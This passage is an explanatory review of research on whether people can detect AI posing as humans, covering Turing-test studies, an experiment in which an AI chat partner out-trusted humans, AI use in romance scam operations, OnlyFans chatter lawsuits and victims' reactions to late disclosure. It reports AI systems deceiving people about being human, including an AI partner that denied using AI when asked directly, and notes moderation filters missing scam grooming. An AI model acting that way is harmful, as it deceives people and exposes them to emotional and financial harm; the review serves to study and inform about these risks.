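Spotting an AI is a different task from spotting a lie, because a message written by an AI can be true. Researchers usually study the task with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators chatted by text with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions. They picked GPT-4o without a persona 21% of the time, and ELIZA 23%.

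The persona was an introverted, nerdy student who is into internet culture, and it seems to have made a large difference. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) analysed 557 pairs of conversations from this research and found that interrogators were right 69% of the time against systems without a persona but only 40% against those with one. People may have been looking for a chatbot's polite, tidy manner, which anyone running a hidden AI can remove with a short instruction.

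People also rely on the wrong signs when they read a finished text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge whether a human or an AI had written self-descriptions, including dating profiles. The participants did little or no better than chance. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but an AI can easily produce all three. When the researchers selected AI texts with such features, participants judged them to be human more often than texts that humans had written.

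Practice may help people recognise AI text. In *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave 300 articles to five such people, whose majority vote was wrong about only one. But Hager and colleagues report that in Jones and Bergen's research, people who used chatbots more often were not consistently better at spotting them. The difference is probably due to the task, since an article has hundreds of words, often in a style that frequent users have seen many times, while a chat has a few short lines from a system told to sound like a student. Using a chatbot to look things up may also teach people less about its prose than using it to write. Gausen and colleagues conclude that people can no longer reliably identify AI text, even when they know that some may appear. That seems right for most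 readers and for short chats, but too strong for practised readers of long texts.

Newer tests haven't been more encouraging. In a Finnish version of the Turing test, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The model passed even though a smaller language might have been harder to imitate. The main counterexample is an older experiment by Restrepo Echavarría, which *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) discusses. People chatted over WhatsApp for about seven minutes and correctly identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten tests. With so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from just over half to nearly all, and the model is now several generations old.

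Software does better than people. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, identified the human conversation in Hager and colleagues' pairs 89% of the time, and the personas didn't help the AIs evade detection. However, someone who is suspicious of a correspondent has only one conversation to check, and GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77% when it judged conversations singly. If it were equally accurate for people and AIs, and 2 in 100 correspondents were hidden AIs, only about 6% of the correspondents it flagged would be AIs. The conversations came from models that are no longer current, so its accuracy on today's models could differ.

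### Does more time help?

A long correspondence makes deception less easy to detect than it would be if a reader's mistakes about each message were independent. A reader who trusts the first message because it is warm and attentive will probably trust the next hundred for the same reason. If the mistakes were independent, a reader who judged each message separately and was right 54% of the time would be right about 79% of the time by majority vote over 101 messages, and would almost always be right over 1,001.

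In the available tests, longer conversations did little to help people identify AI. Hager and colleagues found that accuracy did not improve steadily with length and stayed near chance at most lengths. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people tried to tell AI-written group discussions from human ones, also found no significant effect of length. Accuracy there rose up to eight messages and then fell, though this pattern is tentative.

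The Finnish judges gave their opinion several times during each game. Of all these opinions, 37% were right, 39% were wrong and 24% were undecided. Of the final verdicts, 47% were right, 44% were wrong and 8% were undecided. As they read more, the judges mostly made up their minds, but they didn't get noticeably better at the task.

It is unclear whether knowing a person beforehand helps people spot an impostor. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of friends in *Who are you?*. Each interrogator chatted with a friend and with someone pretending to be that friend, and had up to ten minutes to tell them apart. When the impostor was another friend, interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds, and those who were wrong reported 72% confidence on average. The researchers then built an AI imitation of the lead author from about ten years of his messages. His friends and colleagues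 correctly identified him in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance.

The test was harder for the friends because they had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue an elephant from a skyscraper, so they couldn't ask what they had given each other for a birthday. It was easier because the AI was Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model that a current one would probably outdo. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI imitations failed to fool people who knew the person being imitated but did far better with strangers. Knowing the person could help the friends of someone who hands their messages over to an AI agent, but someone who has only ever written to a hidden AI has no earlier human correspondent to compare it with.

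In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo compared, people correctly judged whether a speaker was lying 56% of the time if they had already seen that speaker, and 52% of the time if they hadn't. But they were also more inclined to believe speakers they had seen before. Even long-term acquaintances detect lies at rates within a few points of 50%.

Attachment probably makes deception harder to notice. If a correspondent forgets in the first week that the reader has a sister, it looks like carelessness or a copied message. After four months of daily letters, the reader is more likely to blame tiredness, and has much more to lose by thinking otherwise. Whitty's interviewees explained away much stranger things than a memory lapse.

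These experiments can't measure whether attachment makes people less suspicious. Jones and Bergen's chats lasted five minutes and Wellyanto's lasted ten. The interrogators had no romantic relationship at stake and knew that one of their two chat partners was an impostor. The case that attachment has this effect therefore rests mainly on research into lies between people and on what scam victims remember. A seven-day experiment in which some participants voiced doubts about their partner comes closer to a real text relationship.

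Time does give people a chance to come across outside evidence, like Epstein's weather report. In research that Bond and DePaulo cite, people who had discovered a real lie said it had often taken them days, weeks or months. People have fewer chances to find such evidence when their correspondent claims to live abroad and they have no friends in common.

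## Can an AI pass as a person for weeks?

In the closest test so far, an AI passed as a person for seven days with 21 of the 22 people who wrote to it. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of how far AI could take over romance-baiting. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that each of them would write to two people on WhatsApp for a week, when one of the two was actually an AI.

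### Seven days with two partners

Thirty-two volunteers, most of them connected with an Indian university, started the study, and 22 finished. They agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner and to send only text. Each partner spent the week trying to win the volunteer's trust, much as a scammer does during grooming, but without romance. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

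| | AI partner | Human partner | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust score, from 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 3.31 | p = 0.007 |
| Volunteers who went along with the app request | 46% (about 10 of 22) | 18% (about 4 of 22) | None reported |
| Share of the volunteers' messages | 70–80% | 20–30% | None reported |

The average scores come from Greenberg's WIRED article, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026). The p-value means that if people trusted both kinds of partner equally, a difference this large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand. The size of the difference is less certain. Calculating back from the p-value gives a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.8 points.

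The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust, meaning whether the volunteer could confide in the partner (p = 0.004), and on feeling connected (p = 0.020). Its leads on whether the partner would keep a promise (p = 0.076) and on a scale of trust in online contacts (p = 0.085) were small enough to be chance. People seem to have found the AI a better listener without being sure it was more dependable. One volunteer called its company "almost addictive".

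Gressel and colleagues describe the AI's share of the messages as nearly twice the human's, but by their own percentages it was more than twice as large (70% against 30%) or four times as large (80% against 20%). The extra contact may explain some of the extra trust. The experiment can't separate the two, though a real scammer who used an AI would benefit from both.

Some volunteers wondered whether this partner was an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was a person. One asked the partner outright whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. The AI also made mistakes that could have given it away, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself a second time. Volunteers accepted the excuse that it was forgetful that day, even though they had been writing to it for no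 more than a week.

At the end, the researchers told the volunteers that one of their partners had been an AI and asked them which. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. Guessing would produce a result at least this good only about once in 16,500 tries. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight bias, meaning that once people knew about the AI, they reinterpreted earlier oddities as obvious signs. Hindsight can explain why the signs came to look obvious, but people could hardly have picked the right partner so often without real signs to go on. The volunteers probably had enough evidence all along but no reason to examine it, as truth-default theory would predict.

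This also qualifies the finding that longer conversations do little to help people identify an AI. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were looking for an AI from the start, but they had only five minutes. A week of messages may help far more when the reader is already looking for an AI. But the volunteers had an easier task than most people would, because they had only two partners to choose between. The message that told them about the AI also described it as "designed to build trust", which may have pointed them towards the friendlier partner.

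### How strong is this evidence?

The app result is weaker than the trust result. Gressel and colleagues call the AI's success rate "significantly higher" but report no test of it. They also give no counts, so ten and four are the nearest whole numbers. Because every volunteer dealt with both partners, a proper test would compare those who agreed only to the AI's request with those who agreed only to the human's. The difference would be significant at the usual 0.05 level only if all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, which would give a p of about 0.03. If three of them did, p would be 0.07, and if none did, 0.18.

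The two requests also differed. The AI asked volunteers to try a productivity app that it claimed to have worked on, while the human partners recommended a puzzle game. The researchers used different apps so that nobody would notice the same request twice. But people may be more willing to help with a friend's project than to play a game, whoever is asking. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings, so the 46% figure is weak evidence of how many people would have lost money.

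The human partners may not have been very good at the job. Greenberg reports that the researchers described the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but according to the paper, these partners came from the university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues think that real scammers, who have months of practice and work under threat, would do better. That isn't certain, since a scam worker who writes to dozens of people at once can give each far less attention.

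None of this affects the finding that the AI passed as human, which doesn't depend on how well the human partners did, but that finding has other weaknesses. Both partners introduced themselves as members of the study team, which gave the volunteers good reason to trust that they were genuine. The daily minimum kept people writing who might otherwise have stopped. Ten of the 32 volunteers withdrew, for lack of time or interest according to the researchers, and many people also escape scams because they lose interest.

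Because the sample was only 22 people, the true share who would notice the AI unaided could be as high as 23%. Gressel and colleagues suggest that the public would be easier to fool than a university sample, which is more used to technology. They may be right, but familiarity with chatbots did not reliably help people spot the AI in the short Turing tests.

### Longer than a week

Evidence beyond seven days is thin. In the longest well-documented conversation, an AI posing as a victim fooled a scammer. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes the system behind it, which attracts scammers and keeps them talking so that researchers can study their methods. The scammer, posing as a Ukrainian beautician, wrote for 28 days to "Jason", the AI's persona as a 53-year-old software engineer. The scammer suggested moving to another messaging app after five days, soon brought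 up Bitcoin, and on day 12 pressed Jason to install a trading app. Jason never did, and the scammer claimed to be very worried about him.

This is a single case that the researchers chose as an illustration, and people supervised what the AI sent. The scammer also had a financial motive to believe Jason was real. Nobody may have been reading Jason's messages very closely, or another AI may have been helping to answer them.

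### What people inside scam operations say

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

According to the study's abstract, 87% of scam labour consists of conversational work that AI could readily take over. The figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff found victims and built their trust, while the rest managed the operation, took the money and ran the technology. Other groups may divide the work differently. The figure is also a count of staff, so it doesn't show that an AI could do everything those staff do.

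From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate, and write replies based on a victim's earlier messages. One worker reported speaking no English. For occasional video calls, workers used software that replaced their face with the persona's. The researchers found most of these interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the sample isn't random, but since all 34 used ChatGPT, AI is unlikely to be rare elsewhere in the industry.

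None of them described an AI that built trust on its own from start to finish, or one that ran a whole scam. The closest example was a bot that sent the opening greetings until someone replied and a worker took over. Senior staff handled the final stage themselves because a mistake there could waste weeks of grooming.

These groups organise their work in a way that would make it easy to bring in an AI. Of the 145 interviewees, 127 described regular handovers, in which a worker passes a victim to someone more senior once the victim is ready to invest. Victims therefore already write to several people who share one name, apparently without noticing. If they trust the persona rather than any particular writer, an AI could take over part of the conversation in the same way.

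Interviewees said the main obstacle to using AI was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an AI model. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg that the groups get this labour for free and can also ransom the workers. One interviewee's family paid $40,000 to get them out of Myanmar.

A newer estimate suggests the opposite. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) simulated romance scams run by AI agents and compared their cost with that of human labour in scam centres. Medium-sized open-source models, which anyone can run on their own computers, cut the cost by more than 90%. Very small models weren't capable enough, and the most advanced models had safety features that prevented this use. Both findings could be right, because AI has become cheaper to run since the interviews, and a worker who can be ransomed may bring in more than they cost. But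 the simulation used an artificial online environment, so it doesn't show that these agents would earn as much from real victims as people do.

Developers' safeguards probably work best when a conversation turns to money. Anthropic, whose Claude model wrote the AI partner's messages, told Greenberg that the model from early 2025 was no longer available. It said the model's successor, Claude Opus 5, had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this figure probably covered conversations with a request to invest, whereas the friendly weeks beforehand contain little that is objectionable. They had tested three companies' moderation filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations that stopped before any request for money. The filters flagged some messages, but always for the wrong reason, such as labeling friendly teasing as harassment.

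### AI in real scams in 2026

AI companies can see some of this activity in their own users' accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a partly automated operation, very likely based in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency to young Indonesian men on social media. The adverts led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked the men what kind of woman and relationship they wanted and sent them on to Telegram. There, automated messages and workers using ChatGPT kept up the romance until a "mentor" took over and pressed the men to pay for a series of tasks. This roughly matches the division of labour the interviewees described, with the most automation at the start and people in charge of the money.

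In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reported on a second network, probably near the Cambodian border town of Poipet. Its members used ChatGPT to create personas, translate messages and carry on long romantic conversations with victims. They also used it to record workers' debts and fines, and to advertise for "chatters", with flights, meals and visas included. The network was still recruiting people to chat, so it had not replaced them with AI.

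OpenAI estimates that each network was in contact with hundreds of targets, but it based these figures on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and could not verify them. OpenAI also sees only the people who use its own models, and *Cheap Date?* suggests that a fully automated scam would more likely run on an open-source model that no company monitors. The lack of such scams in OpenAI's reports is therefore weak evidence that they don't exist.

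For now, AI seems mainly to let each worker handle more people. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar. He played "Ella", a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, using software built on American companies' AI models. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, and he had four days to make each of them fall in love. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month. That is around 1,700 a day, so most can have received little more than a greeting.

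Some schemes charge for the conversation itself instead of promoting a fake investment. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* (September 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that more than 4,700 AI personas on fake dating apps had interacted with 25,000 people. *AI has officially entered the dating scam business* (El Khyat, 2026) describes what may be the same network, in which users bought virtual coins to keep talking. This is probably the largest known case of hidden AI in dating. However, "interacted" could mean exchanging a single message, so the figure doesn't show how many people the personas fooled for long.

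Criminal cases lag behind these reports and don't always involve AI-written text. In October 2026, twin brothers from Ghana and an American woman admitted to a dating-app fraud that took $9 million from victims in 25 US states, Germany and Austria, according to Money Talks News' *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (2026). The AI in that case produced video. This may partly reflect what investigators can prove, since it is easier to show that a recorded face is fake than that an AI drafted a message.

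### When a real person uses AI to write

A dating-app user who has ChatGPT write their messages is much less of a fraud than a romance scammer, and the match can usually meet them soon and compare. If the user is much duller in person than in the messages, the match may have wasted an evening.

The deception lasts longer when a couple rarely meets, or when one partner keeps using AI for the difficult messages. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) uses the term "covert triad" for AI-assisted messages between partners, which fits when only one partner knows about the AI. A careful apology normally shows that the writer thought about what they had done, but an AI can produce one in seconds, so the other partner loses that evidence. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people who know a message is AI-assisted treat it as a poorer guide to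 the sender's moral character. A partner who doesn't know will keep judging the sender's character by it.

### Paid chat and the courts

On OnlyFans, subscribers pay creators, many of them porn performers, for content and private messages. Some creators hire agencies, which employ "chatters" to answer the messages in the creator's name. By 2024, some agencies had begun to use AI for this, and one advertised a bot that "creates authentic connections", according to Reuters' *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don't have to* (2024). These agencies did not tell subscribers, and OnlyFans' terms at the time banned creators from using AI chatbots to write messages.

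The main lawsuits so far are about human chatters, but they raise much the same issue. A subscriber who pays to write to a particular woman is equally mistaken about who is replying whether it is a stranger in an office or an AI. If it is a stranger, a notice that no AI was involved would be true but wouldn't help the subscriber.

Two subscribers, M. Brunner and J. Fry, sued OnlyFans in a proposed class action in Illinois, as 404 Media's *OnlyFans Sued After Two Guys Realized They Might Not Actually Be Talking* reported. The judge told the men to take their case to England, according to The Village Voice's *OnlyFans, Chatter Scams, and the Long Road to England*. OnlyFans' terms of service send disputes to English or Welsh courts. In a similar case, *N.Z. v. Fenix*, a federal judge in California refused in April 2025 to enforce that clause against Californians because enforcing it would have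 substantially weakened their right to sue as a group, as Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Must Defend Against False Ad Class Action in California* (2025) explains.

The judge dismissed the Californian case in December 2025 but allowed the subscribers to rewrite their complaint. Goldman (2025), in *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim*, predicted that many more lawsuits would follow over AI that people had taken for human. On 19 May 2026, the judge permanently dismissed the fraud claims and most of the contract claims, according to internetcases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part* (2026).

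In *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat "chat scam" claims against OnlyFans*, Tushnet (2026) explains why the subscribers lost. OnlyFans couldn't rely entirely on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, because the judge held that it doesn't cover a company's own promises, such as "authentic" relationships with creators. But the offer to "direct message with this user" appeared only on the subscription page, not in the terms of service, which stated that they were the whole agreement. OnlyFans had also mentioned the use of third parties, and the judge counted this against the fraud claim. In their claims against the agencies, the subscribers hadn't specified which false statements each subscriber had seen and relied on, which is hard to do when the deception consists of hundreds of friendly messages and an assumption about who sent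 them.

Only the privacy claim survived outright, though the judge let the subscribers try again with an unfair-competition claim against the agencies and two contract claims against OnlyFans. The privacy claim relies on a US law that forbids video providers from sharing information about what an identifiable customer has watched. The subscribers argue that the agencies did this by letting chatters read subscribers' names, photographs and requests. This claim may be less useful to someone whose messages went to an AI. The law covers sharing information with "any person", so a subscriber might have to show that somebody at the agency or the software company could read it.

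## What happens when people are told the truth late?

The OnlyFans subscribers found out late who had been answering their messages, but their lawsuits were about contracts and privacy, not how the discovery felt. Psychologists have studied how such discoveries feel mainly in romance scam victims. In a 2015 paper on the aftermath of these scams, Buchanan and Whitty used the same 20 interviews as Whitty's seven-stage model. Most of the victims had lost both money and a partner, and most were more upset about losing the partner.

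### Grieving for someone who never existed

People's distress at the loss didn't depend on how much they had paid, and the four who had paid nothing reported much the same distress. Many described the loss as a death. Judy, a widow who had chatted with her scammer for two hours every night, recognised the feeling. When the police came to her house, she first thought they had the wrong person. Then she felt stupid and wanted to shut herself away. She says she got past this by becoming angry with herself, but more with him.

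Buchanan and Whitty compare people's reactions to learning the truth with Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's stages of grief (denial, bargaining, anger, depression and acceptance), though their interviewees moved back and forth between the stages. Two people bargained literally, saying they would pay for the relationship to continue even though they knew it wasn't real. One of them was a heterosexual man, and the police had already told him that he had been writing to a male criminal.

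Most interviewees also found it extremely hard to separate the persona from the criminal. Rose had kept a man's pictures in her house for a year. She accepted that she had been scammed, and she had seen photographs of scammers, but when she reread the emails she still imagined the man in the pictures writing them. She eventually tracked him down and sent him romantic emails, which he did not welcome. Lucy couldn't imagine a criminal writing her poetry, and wondered whether the man had started the correspondence himself and someone else had then taken over his account.

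A person can believe the correction and still have the feelings. This fits the hyperpersonal model, since learning who typed the messages doesn't erase the partner they imagined. Rose's sister kept asking how Rose could have feelings for someone she knew wasn't real, and Rose had no answer that satisfied her.

Criminals take advantage of this. Many of the interviewees went through a second wave of the scam after they had learned the truth. In one case the scammer posed as a police officer who had caught the culprit and would return the money for a fee. In another, the scammer used the truth about his identity to continue the fraud. He admitted to a woman called Vera that he had lied about who he was, revealed that he was of a different ethnicity, and said he loved her. She bought him a webcam so that she could see him. The British authorities had told her to stop talking to him, and at first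 she said she only wanted her money back. In later interviews she believed that he loved her, and she was planning to send him more money.

Few of the victims got much help from the people around them. Betty's children stopped speaking to her when she told them, partly because she had lost their inheritance. Another woman had broken with a close friend who suspected a scam, and was too ashamed to tell the friend she had been right. Martina seemed to be coping best. Her son took her to the bank and sorted out her money, and her children helped her stop picturing the man she had believed in.

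The researchers found these 20 people through the police or an earlier survey, and people who shrugged off a scam are less likely to sit through an interview of three hours or more. Some of the distress may also have had little to do with romance. *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams* includes a case study of 25 Australians who fell for a fake investment. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress were common one to two years later, even among people who had lost little, and some had withdrawn from friends out of shame. The author was one of the 25 and relied on what the others told him, but the case suggests that deception alone can do lasting harm.

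### Why people keep paying after a warning

Scam victims ignore warnings from friends and relatives partly because accepting them makes the loss final. Suppose someone has sent £20,000 and the scammer asks for another £1,000 to release it all. If they think there is a 10% chance that the story is true, the payment looks like a good bet, because a 10% chance of recovering £20,000 is worth £2,000 on average. The real chance is close to zero, but the more they have already paid, the smaller the chance needed to make another £1,000 seem worth sending. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, interviewed 17 young victims of online fraud in China. Some described being in this position after losing a lot of money. "I had to believe in him", one said, despite sometimes suspecting that he was a liar.

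A scammer can also prepare the victim for the warning. If he has said that the bank will probably call to question the payment, as it always does with overseas contracts, the call makes him look better informed. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, examined 60 confirmed cases of romance fraud at six firms. In 42% of them, victims gave their bank misleading explanations, often under the fraudster's influence (*Combating romance fraud*, 2025). Some claimed to have met the person, and one produced fabricated documents. Two of Wen's interviewees responded to a payment warning by asking the scammer about it.

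Shame and isolation make it harder to get a second opinion. Scammers often ask for secrecy, so the victim may have to confess to the relationship before anyone can comment on it. Relatives who find out can make matters worse. Chew and colleagues interviewed clinicians about clients with brain injuries, and the clinicians thought that families' restrictions often added to the risk. One client had been in a scam for many years and was still not convinced it was a scam when the clinician stopped working with him.

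Sometimes the warning is too weak to have any effect. In one of the FCA's cases, a customer told staff about sending cryptocurrency to a "partner" in the military in Iraq and showed them screenshots of their conversations. The staff approved the payment. They spoke to the customer four times without recognising the fraud.

People also take general warnings to be meant for someone else. Nine of Wen's 17 interviewees had seen a warning when they paid. Some thought that everyone got it, or that it was a fault in the app. Wen and colleagues then tested more pointed wording on Alipay, a Chinese payment platform. The existing warning told users to beware of fraud in general, while the strongest new one told them that the current transaction was "highly likely to be deceptive". Fraud followed 0.24% of the old warnings and 0.13% of the new ones. (The paper prints these rates without a percentage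 sign, but its significance tests only fit percentages.)

Most of the payments that Alipay flagged were genuine, and the stronger wording also deterred some of the people making them. The share of genuine payers who went ahead fell from 94.6% to 90.4%. For every 10,000 warnings, the new wording would prevent about 11 frauds and deter about 420 genuine payers.

### How many people stop?

The best-known attempt to reach victims during a scam is Project Sunbird in Western Australia. Police there search financial records for people sending money to five West African countries, and the state's consumer protection agency writes to those who look like victims. The agency first writes to the household, explaining that someone there may be the target of a scam. If the payments continue, it writes to the individual.

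A 2015 article in The Conversation reported that 66% of people who received one of the 1,969 first letters stopped sending money, and a further 14% sent less. Two people told the police they had been close to suicide before the letter came. WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review* gave higher figures for the following year. The national consumer regulator, the ACCC, sent almost 1,500 similar letters in other parts of Australia in 2014, and about 60% of recipients stopped sending money for at least six weeks.

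None of these figures has a comparison group, and some people would have stopped anyway because they had run out of money or become suspicious. A randomised trial gives an idea of how many (Langton and DeLiema, 2025, *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*). The US Postal Inspection Service had intercepted envelopes in which people, most of them older, were sending money to mail scams such as fake lotteries. The control group got their envelopes back with a return-to-sender sticker. A second group also got a letter explaining that they had paid a scammer, and a third got the letter plus five mailings, two weeks apart, that encouraged them to become "fraud fighters".

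*A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports that, over four months, the letter alone reduced repeat payments by 8.6% and the full set of mailings reduced them by 22.4%. *Calling all fraud fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) puts the effect of the full set at five percentage points (p = 0.029) in a trial with 2,253 participants. Together, these figures imply that about 22% of the control group paid again, compared with about 17% of those who got every mailing. The letter alone made a difference of about two points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size.

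| Message | Share who stopped | Share who stopped without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbird, first letter, 2014–15 | 78% over three months, 72% after longer monitoring | Unknown |
| Sunbird, second letter, 2014–15 | 62% over three months, 50% after longer monitoring | Unknown |
| ACCC letter, 2014 | About 60% over at least six weeks | Unknown |
| US letter and five further mailings | About 83% over four months | About 78% |

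As far as the inspectors could see, about 78% of the American control group therefore stopped without any explanation. Sunbird's three-month figure was the same, so its letters may have achieved much less than the percentages suggest. But they may also have achieved more than the American letters, because people in love have stronger reasons to keep paying than people who answer lottery mail, so fewer of them might have stopped unprompted.

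Sunbird's figures also leave out money sent by other routes. In *Fraudsters change tactics as a crackdown cuts some losses* (2016), the criminologist Cassandra Cross points out that scammers had begun asking for payments to other countries, to Australian bank accounts and through prepaid cards. The gap between the two Sunbird figures implies that about one in thirteen of the people who stopped after the first letter later resumed payments that the police could see, as did about one in five of those who stopped after the second. People who have ignored one letter are probably the most committed.

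Repeated personal contact seems more promising. One bank employee sent a customer case studies of romance scams and asked them to look for similarities. When the employee rang back later, the customer had come to suspect fraud. Another firm called one victim 11 times over six weeks. A firm that relied on standard chat scripts got poor results in nearly all the cases the FCA reviewed. Police visits didn't always work either, and one firm closed a customer's account as a last resort. But the FCA looked only at cases where someone had been defrauded, so its review can't show how often any of these methods succeeds. The American trial also suggests that repetition helps, though its later mailings differed from the letter in content as well as number.

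### When an AI wrote the messages

There is much less evidence about people who learn late that they have been writing to an AI, and the best-known example is misleading. Koko is a non-profit service on which people give each other emotional support. According to Gizmodo, helpers in a brief test could have OpenAI's GPT-3 draft a reply, which they could then edit, send or reject. In January 2023 Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received such support and had rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those written by humans alone. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quoted him as adding that the approach failed "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine".

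Morris's later statements don't fit the reading of the Koko case as a natural experiment in late disclosure, in which the same words lost their value when readers found out where they came from. He stressed that Koko had not paired people with GPT-3 without their knowledge, according to IFLScience, which also reported doubts about whether this was consistent with the original tweet. The messages carried a note saying that the helper had written them with "Kokobot". *Mental health support app used AI to counsel patients* (Lethbridge, 2023) reports that the people who "learned" where the messages came from were Morris and his own team. Morris told Gizmodo that messages felt better to him when he could sense a human behind them, and he told NBC News that he had no official data to share, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users (2023)*.

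If Morris's later account is right, the recipients could see the note when they gave their high ratings, which is nearly the opposite of what most readers concluded from the tweet. They may not have read the note. Either way, Koko is not good evidence that late disclosure ruins a message.

Some therapy clients have been surprised to discover that their therapists were using AI. Al-Sibai's *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI* summarises an MIT Technology Review report on therapists who used ChatGPT and similar models without telling their clients, for tasks that included answering emails and messages. One man discovered during a session that his therapist was typing what he said into ChatGPT. Another client, who had written to her therapist about her dog's death, felt betrayed when she found a leftover line from the AI at the top of the consoling reply.

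These clients knew who their therapist was, and nobody had invented a persona. They lost the assurance that the therapist had listened and thought about the answer, which is much of what a client pays for. Some also lost control of private information, which would be a reason for anger even if the AI's advice was excellent. The report covered people who were upset, so it can't show how many clients would mind.

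People also reacted angrily when the deception involved strangers. In April 2025 the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months. Some of the accounts had claimed relevant personal experience, including one that posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Many members were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

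Someone persuaded by these comments might reasonably keep the new opinion if it rested on an argument, which is equally good whoever makes it, but they have lost their reason for holding it if it rested on the testimony of a supposed rape victim. The exchanges were short and public, and the anger was about consent and lying, so we can't tell from this case what happens when someone loses a correspondent they had grown attached to.

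The seven-day experiment came closer, but the main result of its debriefing was that most volunteers could then pick out the AI, which measures recognition rather than grief.

### A criminal or nobody

People who learn that their partner was a criminal also learn that a real person read their secrets and used them. Judy felt that a gang of men had been laughing at her, and she and others compared the experience to rape. People who learn that an AI wrote the letters might be spared some of this if no human read the conversation. But hidden AIs have operators, and in a scam the operator may well have read everything, so a platform that tells a user "it was only a bot" could be offering false comfort.

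A criminal also gives the victim someone to be angry with. Judy recovered through anger, and another interviewee, Jane, thought that seeing the man in prison would really help. A person who has confided in an AI could blame the company or swindler behind it, if they can find out who that is. Otherwise they may blame themselves, as most of the scam victims did anyway. Buchanan and Whitty cite research in which people who blamed themselves for a trauma recovered less well. An AI could therefore be harder to get over than a criminal, but that is conjecture, and the relief of learning that nobody was laughing at them could easily outweigh this effect.

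People's feelings probably also persist after they learn that the writer was an AI. When Rose reread her emails, she pictured the man in the photographs, and what she knew about the real writer made little difference. It probably would have made no more difference if the real writer had been an AI. People deceived by an AI probably feel ashamed too. Epstein published his story, but he was an expert and could tell it as a joke. Someone who had planned a marriage might tell nobody.

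The figures on stopping count payments, so they don't apply directly to relationships with a hidden AI. A person can stop paying while continuing to write, or leave an AI that never asked for money. The most severe trauma in the interviews also had causes that need not be present with an AI correspondent, such as financial ruin or, for three women, armed captivity in Ghana.

When a scam ends, the scammer stops writing or comes back for more money. An AI could keep writing in the same style, with the same memories, after the person knows what it is, and this difference could matter more than any of the others. Two of the 20 interviewees said they would have paid for something like that. We can only guess whether many people would accept such an offer, but an operator who had deceived them would have an obvious motive to make it.

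How people hear the news may also affect them. Victims whom the police approached generally found the officers kind and the contact helpful, although some fell in love with an officer. Those who went to the police themselves often found them indifferent. Buchanan and Whitty recommend offering counselling when the police break the news. A dating site that discovers thousands of AI personas among its members is more likely to send everyone the same email than to contact each person individually.

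## What do disclosure laws require?

A company writing to someone in the European Union as Ivana today would have to disclose that she is an AI no later than the first letter. California's BOT Act would require disclosure only if the company was using her to sell something or influence a vote. Most disclosure laws place the duty on the company that provides the AI, and most require a notice at or near the start. They differ on whether the company must notify people who already know, and on how often it must repeat the notice.

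### The European Union

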